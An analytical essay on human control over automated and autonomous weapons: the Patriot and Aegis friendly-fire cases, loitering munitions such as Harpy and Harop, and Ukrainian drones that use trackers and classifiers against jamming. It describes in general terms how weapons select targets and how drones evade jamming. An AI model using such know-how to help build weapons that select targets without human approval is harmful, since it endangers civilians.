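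But the board also found problems that no operator could have solved at the console. The IFF systems on coalition aircraft "performed very poorly", as they had in exercises before the war, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed them. The links that should have combined Patriot's radar picture with those of other sensors did not exist, so a battery could be "very much alone". The crew that fired on the Tornado needed a second source of information, and another manual control would have done little to provide it. The board also suggested safe return corridors for aircraft.

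It also called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", and a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, said the report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may well be true in the Tornado's case, because the software correctly applied criteria that were too broad.

Hawley's account may be biased, since he had warned the Army in 1992 and had reason to feel vindicated. But the board backed his team's main recommendations, and the Army's own inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in Patriot training and a "blind faith in technology". One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

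### What the Army changed

The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from attacking a track until an operator explicitly consents. It has the same effect as leaving the launchers on standby, but lets the crew prepare to fire. The Army also added more oversight to the chain of command that approves attacks, included cases like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to question the system's identification of a track.

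Changing how crews learned proved harder. Hawley's team set up a demonstration course in which experienced operators coached soldiers through deliberate practice. The results were good, and Patriot units were then able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army changed little about how it taught. It also kept moving soldiers between jobs. Research suggests that even basic proficiency takes several years of full-time work, and few soldiers stayed at the console that long. In 2017, Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned.

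He wants to keep the automatic mode because he thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insists on approving every step. He asks users to accept that the system can be wrong, crews to train on difficult cases, and developers to test designs with operators while there is still time to change them. Even so, he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, so his remedies can only reduce the risk.

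### Iran Air 655

Crews who made their own judgements also made fatal mistakes, so too much trust in automation is not the whole explanation. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had Aegis, shot down Iran Air flight 655, a civilian Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

According to the analysis that Kahn and colleagues summarise, Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. A naval analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought an F-14 fighter was diving to attack their ship.

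The crew of the *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*. Under this stress, the crew seems to have mistaken the aircraft for the threat it expected. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as the reverse of automation bias, because the crew went against what the system showed.

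Aegis might not have done better on its own, because it would still have followed doctrine statements chosen by the same anxious crew. A rule that applied only to fast objects just above the sea would have spared a climbing airliner, but a rule to attack any unidentified aircraft that came close might not have.

The *Vincennes* crew had correct data and the power not to fire, but they still shot down Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The case is therefore poor evidence that automation alone causes such accidents, and better evidence that an attack is not necessarily under control just because a person decided on it.

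### Is the job itself the problem?

In a 2021 report for Drone Wars UK, Bode and Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and studied human-machine interaction in four sets of failures: Iran Air flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines flight 17 (shot down over Ukraine in 2014) and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 (shot down in Iran in 2020).

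Bode and Watts conclude that human control over particular attacks can become "meaningless" because of the speed of air defence systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on their operators. Operators may have too little time to question a system's choice of target. They may also lack sufficient understanding of how it made that choice, its known weaknesses or what is in the sky around them. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand the system and the situation, and have a real chance to scrutinise the choice of target.

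This fits the 2003 cases well. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not know that a friendly aircraft was coming in to land. The tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready status misunderstood, or forgot, what the system would do next. The paper's conditions are less helpful for the *Vincennes*, where the correct information was available but the crew had difficulty taking it in during a battle.

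The method also has limits. The catalogue shows what the 28 systems can do, but how crews use them is harder to establish from public information. Armed forces publish little about which modes they use, how often operators intervene or how many mistakes operators catch. The report's first recommendation is that states bring these practices "into the open", which suggests that much remains hidden. The detailed cases are all failures, so they can show how control breaks down but not how often, because the news seldom covers crews that notice a false track and hold their fire.

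Kahn and colleagues offer a more hopeful comparison, between Patriot and Aegis, which have closely matching modes. In both systems, people can identify tracks by hand, or let the computer identify them, recommend attacks or carry them out. The Army made automatic engagement the default on Patriot and trained crews to react quickly. On Aegis, the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, which they could do by hand even with automatic modes switched on. In its 1991 training material, the Navy warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and placed responsibility firmly on the crew.

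This suggests that human control depends a good deal on rules and training, and that an armed force that buys an automatic system does not have to run it automatically. Bode and Watts would agree that training is necessary, but they say it is "not a panacea", because operators have to do an impossibly complex job in very little time.

Kahn and colleagues compare the two services' rules and accidents but give no rate of mistakes for either, so the comparison is inconclusive. The crews' conditions also differed: Patriot crews in 2003 were looking for a few ballistic missiles amid a huge amount of friendly air traffic, while Aegis crews usually work at sea. The Navy's scepticism was also less protective than it sounds. The same training material told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no IFF reply. But it added that if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an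 enemy", advice that would have led a crew to fire at the Tornado too.

### The *Gettysburg* in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

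Like the *Vincennes*, the *Gettysburg* used Aegis, and again people made the decision. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and anti-ship missiles at the group that night. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation found that people on the *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

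Automation did play a part this time, in identifying the aircraft. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and so had Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. They therefore took the absence of a friendly signal as information about the aircraft, when it was caused by a fault in their own equipment. A radar aircraft that might have helped also had radar trouble, and the *Gettysburg* had reduced its own radar coverage until shortly before the attack so that a helicopter could land.

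A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem went well beyond this one ship. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Yet the summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only insufficient joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that others on the cruiser did not do enough to check or challenge what was happening. These failures were real. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that night's mission.

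The investigation held the ship's captain responsible and judged the decision to fire wrong on the information available. It also found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the crew could not help. Air Force Times reported that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of a possible mistake, with a voice on the radio calling "Stop shooting at us". Everyone who was needed to stop the attack was at their post, and they had more time than a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile.

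The *Gettysburg* case counts against the view that the Navy's approach is enough. Training people to make the decisions themselves does not help much if they have wrong information and nobody questions it. But the case also supports Hawley's point about trust, since investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

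Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, which sounds like another Patriot case.

Later reports suggest that a pilot was responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to have shot down the aircraft. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that an unnamed American official told the Wall Street Journal that one pilot had launched three missiles, and that another official said Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before. The attack apparently took place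 within visual range, which The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* describes as harder to explain than a mistake at long distance. CENTCOM declined to comment on the pilot's suspected role during its investigation.

On 4 December 2026, one American aircraft shot down another, an F-16, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in and near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the pilot ejected and was in good condition. The military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's current term for "friendly fire", and said a full investigation was still under way. As in Kuwait, nothing made public so far suggests that a weapon chose its target or fired automatically.

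## How did loitering munitions bring autonomy into attack?

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot wait for targets to approach, while a loitering munition flies out to search for them. Phalanx ignores anything that is stationary or heading elsewhere. A weapon that searches can't rule out targets this way, so a radar, a truck or a group of soldiers can match its target profile without threatening anyone at that moment.

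Ordinary homing missiles search very little. Paul Scharre, quoted in Lipton (2023), compares such a missile to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect", meaning that a person has already chosen the target. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that also homes in on radars, can search for two and a half hours and fly more than 480 kilometres.

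A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in four and a half minutes, and 100 kilometres in two and a half hours. An officer launching a HARM therefore has to consider traffic within about three kilometres of the radar, while an officer launching a Harpy would have to consider traffic within 100 kilometres of a radar that nobody may have located yet.

### Harpy, from launch to dive

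Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy the radars that guide air-defence missiles. Brookings reports that such missiles had shot down more than 200 American aircraft in Vietnam alone. The US Air Force had responded with "Wild Weasel" flights, in which one aircraft drew a missile battery's attention so that others could attack it. Harpy both searches for the radars and attacks them, without putting a pilot at risk.

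*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes how Harpy works, relying mostly on material from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Before launch, the crew enters a loitering area and the radio frequencies of the radars it wants to destroy. The 114-kilogram Harpy launches from a canister on a truck, flies itself to the area and circles. Its only sensor is a receiver for radar signals. If a signal matches one of the stored frequencies, Harpy dives on the source without anyone's approval. If the radar switches off before Harpy hits it, Harpy breaks off and resumes circling.

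A Harpy can still help the attacker after breaking off. A radar crew can try to outlast a HARM by switching off for five minutes, but to outlast a Harpy it would have to stay off for hours, and the attacker's aircraft can fly past during that time. IAI now advertises an endurance of nine hours, so the two-and-a-half-hour figure presumably describes an earlier version.

A radar signal is about as good a target profile as an autonomous weapon can have, because few civilians operate air-defence radars. But Harpy has no camera. Like any weapon that responds only to radar signals, it can't detect who or what is near the antenna, or whether the radar's crew is trying to surrender. If both armies use the same model of radar, the signal also doesn't show which army the radar belongs to.

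*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) called weapons that select and attack targets on their own "rare exceptions". The example experts usually give is the Harpy loitering munition. *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, still listed "Harpy-class loitering munitions" among the weapons in service that can do this. But it remains unclear whether any armed force has fielded such weapons in an autonomous mode, as *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) points out.

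### Harop brings back the operator

IAI began work on Harop, a successor to Harpy, in the late 1990s and showed it at an Indian air show in 2009. Harop is slightly heavier and, like Harpy, flies itself to a waiting area, but it also has a daylight and infrared camera and a two-way radio link. The operator directs it towards a target, selects the target on the video image and orders the attack. Harop then tracks the target and dives. The operator can call off the dive and try again with the same munition.

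Harpy's crew makes all its decisions before launch. Harop's operator also chooses where to send the munition, but can then redirect it, look at the target and abort the attack.

IAI probably had practical reasons for this. Harpy is useless against a radar that stays off or a missile launcher that never transmits. A camera can find both, which greatly widened the range of possible targets, but the software of the time was not good at interpreting images, so the operator had to return to do it. The operator depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

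IAI's later models took different approaches. Harpy NG, presented in 2016, covers more radar frequencies and flies for longer. If it can't find its assigned target, it can attack a secondary one that the crew has programmed. The Mini Harpy of 2019 has both a radar receiver and a camera. IAI says it can attack autonomously or under an operator who keeps control "up to the last moment". In the second mode, the receiver can point the camera at a suspected radar so the operator can look at it before approving the attack.

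### Why the United States held back

The US Navy had a searching weapon before Harpy, the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which it fielded in the early 1980s. A crew fired it in the direction of an enemy ship, at an estimated distance. If the missile found nothing there, it flew a search pattern with its radar over the area that the ship could have reached since the launch. For a ship with top speed *v* and a flight lasting *t*, that area is

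area to search = π(*vt*)²

A warship that can travel at 55 kilometres an hour may be 27.5 kilometres from its last known position after half an hour, so the missile has to search almost 2,400 square kilometres. After an hour the area is four times as large, and merchant ships may be sailing anywhere in it.

The Navy never used the missile in combat and later withdrew it. CNAS gives no reason. An obvious possible reason is the danger of sinking the wrong ship, but the collapse of the Soviet Union also removed the fleet that the missile was meant to fight. The Navy still wanted a long-range anti-ship Tomahawk. In 2016 it asked for $434 million to start modifying 245 land-attack Tomahawks to hit ships up to 1,000 nautical miles away, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. By 2021 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was reporting on the development of a "Maritime Strike Tomahawk". A new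 anti-ship missile does not have to search as the old one did, especially if the crew can send it updates in flight.

Tacit Rainbow, an American missile of the 1980s, was closer to Harpy. It was designed to circle until an enemy radar switched on. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1991 after test problems, delays and rising costs, so the cancellation is weak evidence of attitudes to autonomy.

The American military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, which fired and then hid. It could fly out about 110 kilometres, search 160 square kilometres and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. Tests were successful, but CNAS reports that defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in larger or longer searches. A radio link would have let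 a person check the target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

Robert Work, who wrote the CNAS paper, is a former deputy defence secretary who argues that the United States has been careful with autonomy, so the LOCAAS example suits his argument. Still, he gives a specific reason for the decision, and the Pentagon did give up a weapon that worked. IAI faced a similar choice with Harop and used a radio link despite its cost and weakness.

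### From radars to people

From about 2010, manufacturers made loitering munitions small enough for infantry. The American Switchblade 300 comes in a launch tube that a soldier can carry and flies for about 15 minutes. American special forces reportedly used it in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, says the operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the munition there and keeps the target in view. Estimates of its price range from $6,000 to about $50,000, compared with roughly $140,000 for a Hellfire, a missile that larger drones carry.

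Russia's Lancet-3 carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and can reportedly receive target information from a separate reconnaissance drone. Turkey's Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram quadcopter with a range of ten kilometres, best known for an alleged autonomous attack in Libya that experts still dispute. These weapons use cameras, and camera guidance became far more important once jamming in Ukraine began to cut radio links.

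A Switchblade operator has more control over a particular attack than a Harpy crew, because the operator sees the target and only minutes pass between launch and impact. But the targets are harder to judge. Bode and Watts argue that a tank is very likely to remain a military object, while a person's status can change. Someone who was fighting may now be wounded or surrendering, and someone holding a tool may never have been a fighter. The operator also has to make this judgment near the front, possibly under fire, whereas Bode and Watts note that advertisements tend to show operators working in calm and orderly surroundings.

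### Twenty-four munitions and their brochures

In a 2023 study, Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states, which at least 16 states had acquired. Three are mainly for use against radars, eight against armour and 13 against soldiers or light vehicles. Bode and Watts treated flying and targeting separately, so having an autopilot doesn't make a munition's attack autonomous. They worked from brochures, official statements, press reports and social media posts, and did not observe any tests.

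All 24 munitions seem to have some ability to navigate on their own. Manufacturers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and most have an abort function. At least eight appear to have software for recognising targets or objects, and 18 are sold for use in cities and other populated areas. Bode and Watts conclude that many loitering munitions have a "latent" ability to find, select and attack targets without approval, even if armed forces don't use them that way.

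This conclusion relies heavily on companies' descriptions of their own products, and companies use the word "autonomous" loosely. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says it strikes "operator-designated targets". The Polish company WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate. Both munitions steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen, which is terminal guidance. Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, says that companies "talk up" autonomy that is often just terminal guidance.

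Companies also have reasons to play autonomy down. Before a 2021 UN report linked Kargu-2 to the alleged attack in Libya, its manufacturer, STM, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning. Afterwards, STM said that the operator fully performs every strike. A 2018 promotional video had advertised Kargu-2's ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget", but only after someone entered the target's coordinates, so the munition was not selecting the target itself. The same video also seemed to show the munition detecting a parked pick-up truck and hitting it. The Australian company DefendTex said its systems "will never be autonomous", yet its Drone40 is one of the eight munitions in the catalogue with apparent recognition software.

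Bode and Watts acknowledge most of this, writing that they cannot know whether armed forces use the functions they found. But their word "many" is too strong, because eight munitions are a third of the sample and recognition software may only draw a box around a truck on the operator's screen. At one point they also attribute the latent ability to the munitions they examined in general, which the catalogue doesn't support.

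The weaker claim, that manufacturers could add this ability without much new hardware, is quite plausible. A munition with a camera, software that recognises trucks and a tracker that steers into whatever the operator marks has most of the parts of an autonomous weapon. The operator's approval may then be little more than a step in the software. In a later article, Bode and Watts quote AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". His remark shows what a manufacturer thinks it could sell, but independent tests would be needed to show how often the munition would pick the wrong truck.

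Bode and Watts also worry about range. They say the smaller munitions can fly between five and 50 kilometres, so anything within that distance that matches the profile may become a target. A 50-kilometre range covers about 7,900 square kilometres. Two munitions in the sample, SkyStriker and Orbiter 1K, have a range of 100 kilometres, which covers four times that area. But this concern applies only if the munition selects its own target. If an operator has to approve each one, a longer range extends the weapon's reach, as it does for artillery, without making it less certain what the weapon will hit.

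### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh for six weeks in the autumn of 2020. Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all loitering munitions of Israeli design. It seems to have used such weapons mainly against radars and missile launchers at first, and later against artillery, armoured vehicles, supply lines and soldiers gathering behind the front.

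Azerbaijan reportedly turned old Antonov An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted bait and flew them towards Armenia's air defences. When the Armenian radars tracked the biplanes, Harops attacked the radars. Brookings writes that with the air defences gone, Azerbaijan could attack tanks and other heavy equipment at little risk. It adds that the Armenian defences were older models, so a better-equipped opponent might have fared better.

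It is hard to tell how much control people had over these attacks. Joël Postma, an analyst whom Bode and Watts quote, writes that Harop "picked up the radar signal" and flew into the target, which sounds like how Harpy attacks. But IAI says a Harop operator picks the target on video, and the catalogue lists cameras as Harop's only sensors. Azerbaijan's Harops may have had a radar receiver that the public descriptions leave out, which they would have needed to attack as Harpy does. Or other equipment may have located the radars, and operators may have steered the Harops towards them.

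SkyStriker's operator reportedly inspects the target on video and can abort the attack until two seconds before impact. The process has been described as "really just dragging an icon on the screen".

In 2016, during an earlier round of fighting, a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that a Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. If his account is right, an operator probably chose the bus using the Harop's camera, because a munition that responds only to radar signals would not have attacked it.

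Nobody has established how many of the roughly 4,000 Armenian soldiers who died in 2020 were killed by loitering munitions. Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted videos of drone strikes daily and showed them on big screens in Baku. Analysts have used such footage to count destroyed vehicles, but it often doesn't show which weapon hit them, and the ministry had little reason to post strikes that missed.

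### Who has them

Israel has sold Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and possibly to Chile. The sale to China later led to a dispute with the United States, which objected to Israel upgrading the weapons. Taiwan has developed a similar radar-hunting weapon, Chien Hsiang. One report calls it "a near-copy" of Harpy, but its developer says the similarities are "coincidental". Taiwan planned to have 104 by 2025, for possible use against Chinese air defences, so China and Taiwan may now both have weapons of this kind.

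Buyers of the Harop include Azerbaijan, India, Morocco and Turkey. Brookings also lists Germany as a buyer of loitering munitions, but according to Watts and Bode, the German army signed a contract for Harops in 2009, tested them with a German reconnaissance drone and decided against buying the combined system. Some buyers have become producers. Azerbaijan makes the Orbiter 1K under an Israeli licence, and an Indian company has reportedly made SkyStriker with Elbit since 2021.

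The analyst Dan Gettinger, cited by Bode and Watts, estimates that the number of states producing loitering munitions rose from about ten in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. There seems to be no comparable count for 2025 or 2026, and no reliable count of all the states that own them. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, but that figure includes ships' guns such as Phalanx. The 2023 catalogue lists five users of Harpy, including Israel.

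## How do drones in the Ukraine war keep attacking when their radio link is jammed?

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into its target while watching the picture from its camera. Like the operator of a Harop or a Switchblade, the pilot needs a working radio link to choose a target on video. Both armies in Ukraine use huge numbers of FPV drones. Ukraine's procurement agency alone delivered 2.4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025).

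Both armies jam the radio links between pilots and drones by broadcasting noise that drowns out the signals. To get around jamming, they steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. Others have onboard guidance that lets them finish the attack without the pilot.

### Why the link fails near the target

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early-2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second needs ten seconds to cross 250 metres. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 110 metres in that time, so a drone that only holds its last course will probably miss. Larger Russian jammers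 cover much wider areas, and Ukrainian pilots also lose drones to their own side's jamming.

The link can fail even without jamming, because a drone that flies too low drops below the pilot's radio horizon. Over flat ground, a pilot with an antenna five metres up can in principle reach a drone 50 kilometres away if it is flying at 100 metres, but only 13 kilometres away if it is flying at one metre. Hills, trees and buildings usually block the signal much sooner. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video just as the drone descends on its target. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, during which a moving truck travels another 20 to 30 metres.

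Pilots told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, though highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, found the drones so easy to jam that he left "a bit disillusioned" (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*).

### Fibre-optic cable

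A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the drone isn't limited by the radio horizon. Russia began using these drones effectively in mid-2024, and Ukraine then raced to catch up. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) notes that the idea is not very sophisticated, since armies have guided missiles by wire for decades. Sass, in *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, puts the drones' range at up to 30 kilometres.

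Both armies have kept developing ways to beat jamming other than fiber-optic cable. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, therefore seems to go too far in saying that the cable made the contest between drones and jammers obsolete. A cable can snag, its fixed length limits how far the drone can fly, and its weight reduces the explosives the drone can carry. Each drone also still needs its own pilot all the way to the target, so the cable doesn't ease Ukraine's shortage of soldiers.

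The pilot of a fibre-optic drone has more control than almost anyone else who fires a weapon from a distance. They choose the target, watch it until impact and can steer the drone away in the last second if a civilian appears. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so it doesn't force an army to automate the end of an attack, at least against targets the cable can reach.

### The pilot marks a target and the drone finishes the attack

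Onboard guidance relies on a tracker, which is software that follows an object a person has marked. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law flew an unarmed drone towards a car that a colleague was driving. The pilot selected the car on a monitor, and a red flash showed that the tracker had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

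The tracker searches each new camera image for the marked object, and a second program steers the drone towards it. Both programs run on board, so the drone no longer needs the radio link. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the method to focus tracking in a digital camera. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose a truck when it drives into shadow. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says his company's software recognises the truck itself, so it keeps tracking the truck through shadows and trees.

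This is terminal guidance, which Ukrainians often call last-mile targeting. The pilot still decides which object to attack and when to lock on. The Fourth Law's drone then takes over for the last 500 metres, or about 20 seconds at 25 metres per second. Some systems let the pilot make small corrections if the link survives. In the terms used for other weapons, the pilot is in the loop when choosing the target but drops out of it if the link fails afterwards, because nobody can then call off the attack.

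A drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person has already chosen the particular target. Gunners have never been able to call back a shell either, but a drone's tracker, unlike a shell, can switch to the wrong object. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. On a busy road, the same error could make a drone aimed at a lawful target hit a civilian vehicle instead.

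### When software proposes the target

A classifier identifies the kinds of object in the picture by itself, and can mark every truck in view, including ones the pilot has missed. Martyshchenko's October 2026 article *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, now without an operator") quotes a Ukrainian who praised the software for putting a box around a target a kilometre away that the person might not even see.

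The Bumblebee, an American FPV drone made by Perennial Autonomy, uses a classifier in this way. The software identifies possible targets "which the human operator then chooses from", according to a source close to the company quoted by the defence publisher Janes (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). The source added that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection.

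The pilot still decides whether to attack and which of the marked objects to hit. But the software now influences what the pilot notices, and a pilot who can't make out a marked object has little basis for rejecting it as a target. In that case, whether the pilot approves the right target depends on how accurate the classifier is.

Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. This is partly because Ukraine's huge store of training footage comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. In Euromaidan Press' 2026 article *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted. Snow can cause errors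 if the classifier's training footage included too little of it, and Russian crews have painted zebra stripes on vehicles to make them harder to recognise.

Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told the same outlet that his software identifies Russian vehicles with over 80 per cent certainty. In his demonstration, the percentages appeared above the vehicles on the screen, so they seem to be the software's own confidence scores, which do not measure how often it is right. Recognising a truck also does not show whether soldiers or civilians are in it.

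### When the drone finds its own way

Visual navigation guides a drone to the target area without satellite signals or a pilot. The drone's software works out its position by comparing roads, rivers and other landmarks in the camera's view with stored satellite images. A drone with only this technology still relies on people to choose the target. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone flies parts of its route autonomously, but when CSIS wrote about it, a person still flew most of the final approach. One operator described mission plans of 15 to 20 pages that set out the target, the air defences and the flight minute by minute.

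A drone that can both navigate and track a target by itself can attack long after a person has chosen the target. In a Ukrainian test that the Kyiv Independent watched, a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from several angles and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which then searched for that car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it found the car without help from its operators. A person had chosen that particular car, but in a real attack they wouldn't know who had got into it since.

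Adding a classifier can let the drone, rather than a person, choose the particular target. If people choose only an area and a type of vehicle, and the drone attacks the first match without approval, it is an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition. It works like the radar-seeking munition over the valley, but it looks for images of trucks instead of radar signals, and civilians also drive many trucks. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports in 2025 that Russia was testing such a drone.

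It is unclear whether Ukraine's Hornet, also made by Perennial Autonomy, belongs in this category. The Hornet is a fixed-wing loitering munition used against trucks and other equipment far behind the front. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on Russian studies of wreckage, says the software shows the operator what types of target it has detected and the operator picks one. Janes describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". Ukraine's defence ministry has described its mid-range drones in general terms, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry says an operator flies the drone at first, then onboard systems take over in the target area, recognise a valid target, mark it and dive. Its account does not mention anyone approving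 the target.

Each of these descriptions may be accurate for some flights. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that his unit had fitted its mid-range drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which would let an operator approve a target from far away. Some Hornets carry them too. On a flight without a link, nobody could approve a target. Ukraine's stated policy is to keep a human in the loop, but no public evidence shows how often an operator approved the specific truck a Hornet hit.

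### Prices and hit rates

The Fourth Law's guidance module cost $50 to $100 in early 2025, according to CSIS, and RBC-Ukraine reported in November that this was less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. At that price, even a small rise in the hit rate makes the module worth buying. If pilots hit with 20 per cent of their drones, a module that adds a tenth to the price of each drone covers its cost once it raises the hit rate to 22 per cent.

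Its maker claims far more. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that in one brigade's preliminary results, the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent. In September 2025 he made a more modest claim to UNITED24 Media, reported by Litnarovych, that the module made strikes two to four times more effective. CSIS gives a rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent for autonomous navigation, and says units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS's hit rates and drone counts are consistent, since a 12 per cent hit rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75 per cent rate means between one and two. But they come from the same paper, so they don't confirm each other.

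Nobody seems to have published an independent test. It is also unclear whether the percentages count every drone launched or only those whose pilots managed to lock on, which would leave out drones that jamming brought down on the way. The improvement also depends on the pilot. Skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so for them a rate of 80 per cent would be 1.6 to 2.7 times as high.

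Autonomous guidance may help novices more than experts. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. An army short of trained pilots can therefore have many more people fly drones.

### How many drones have it?

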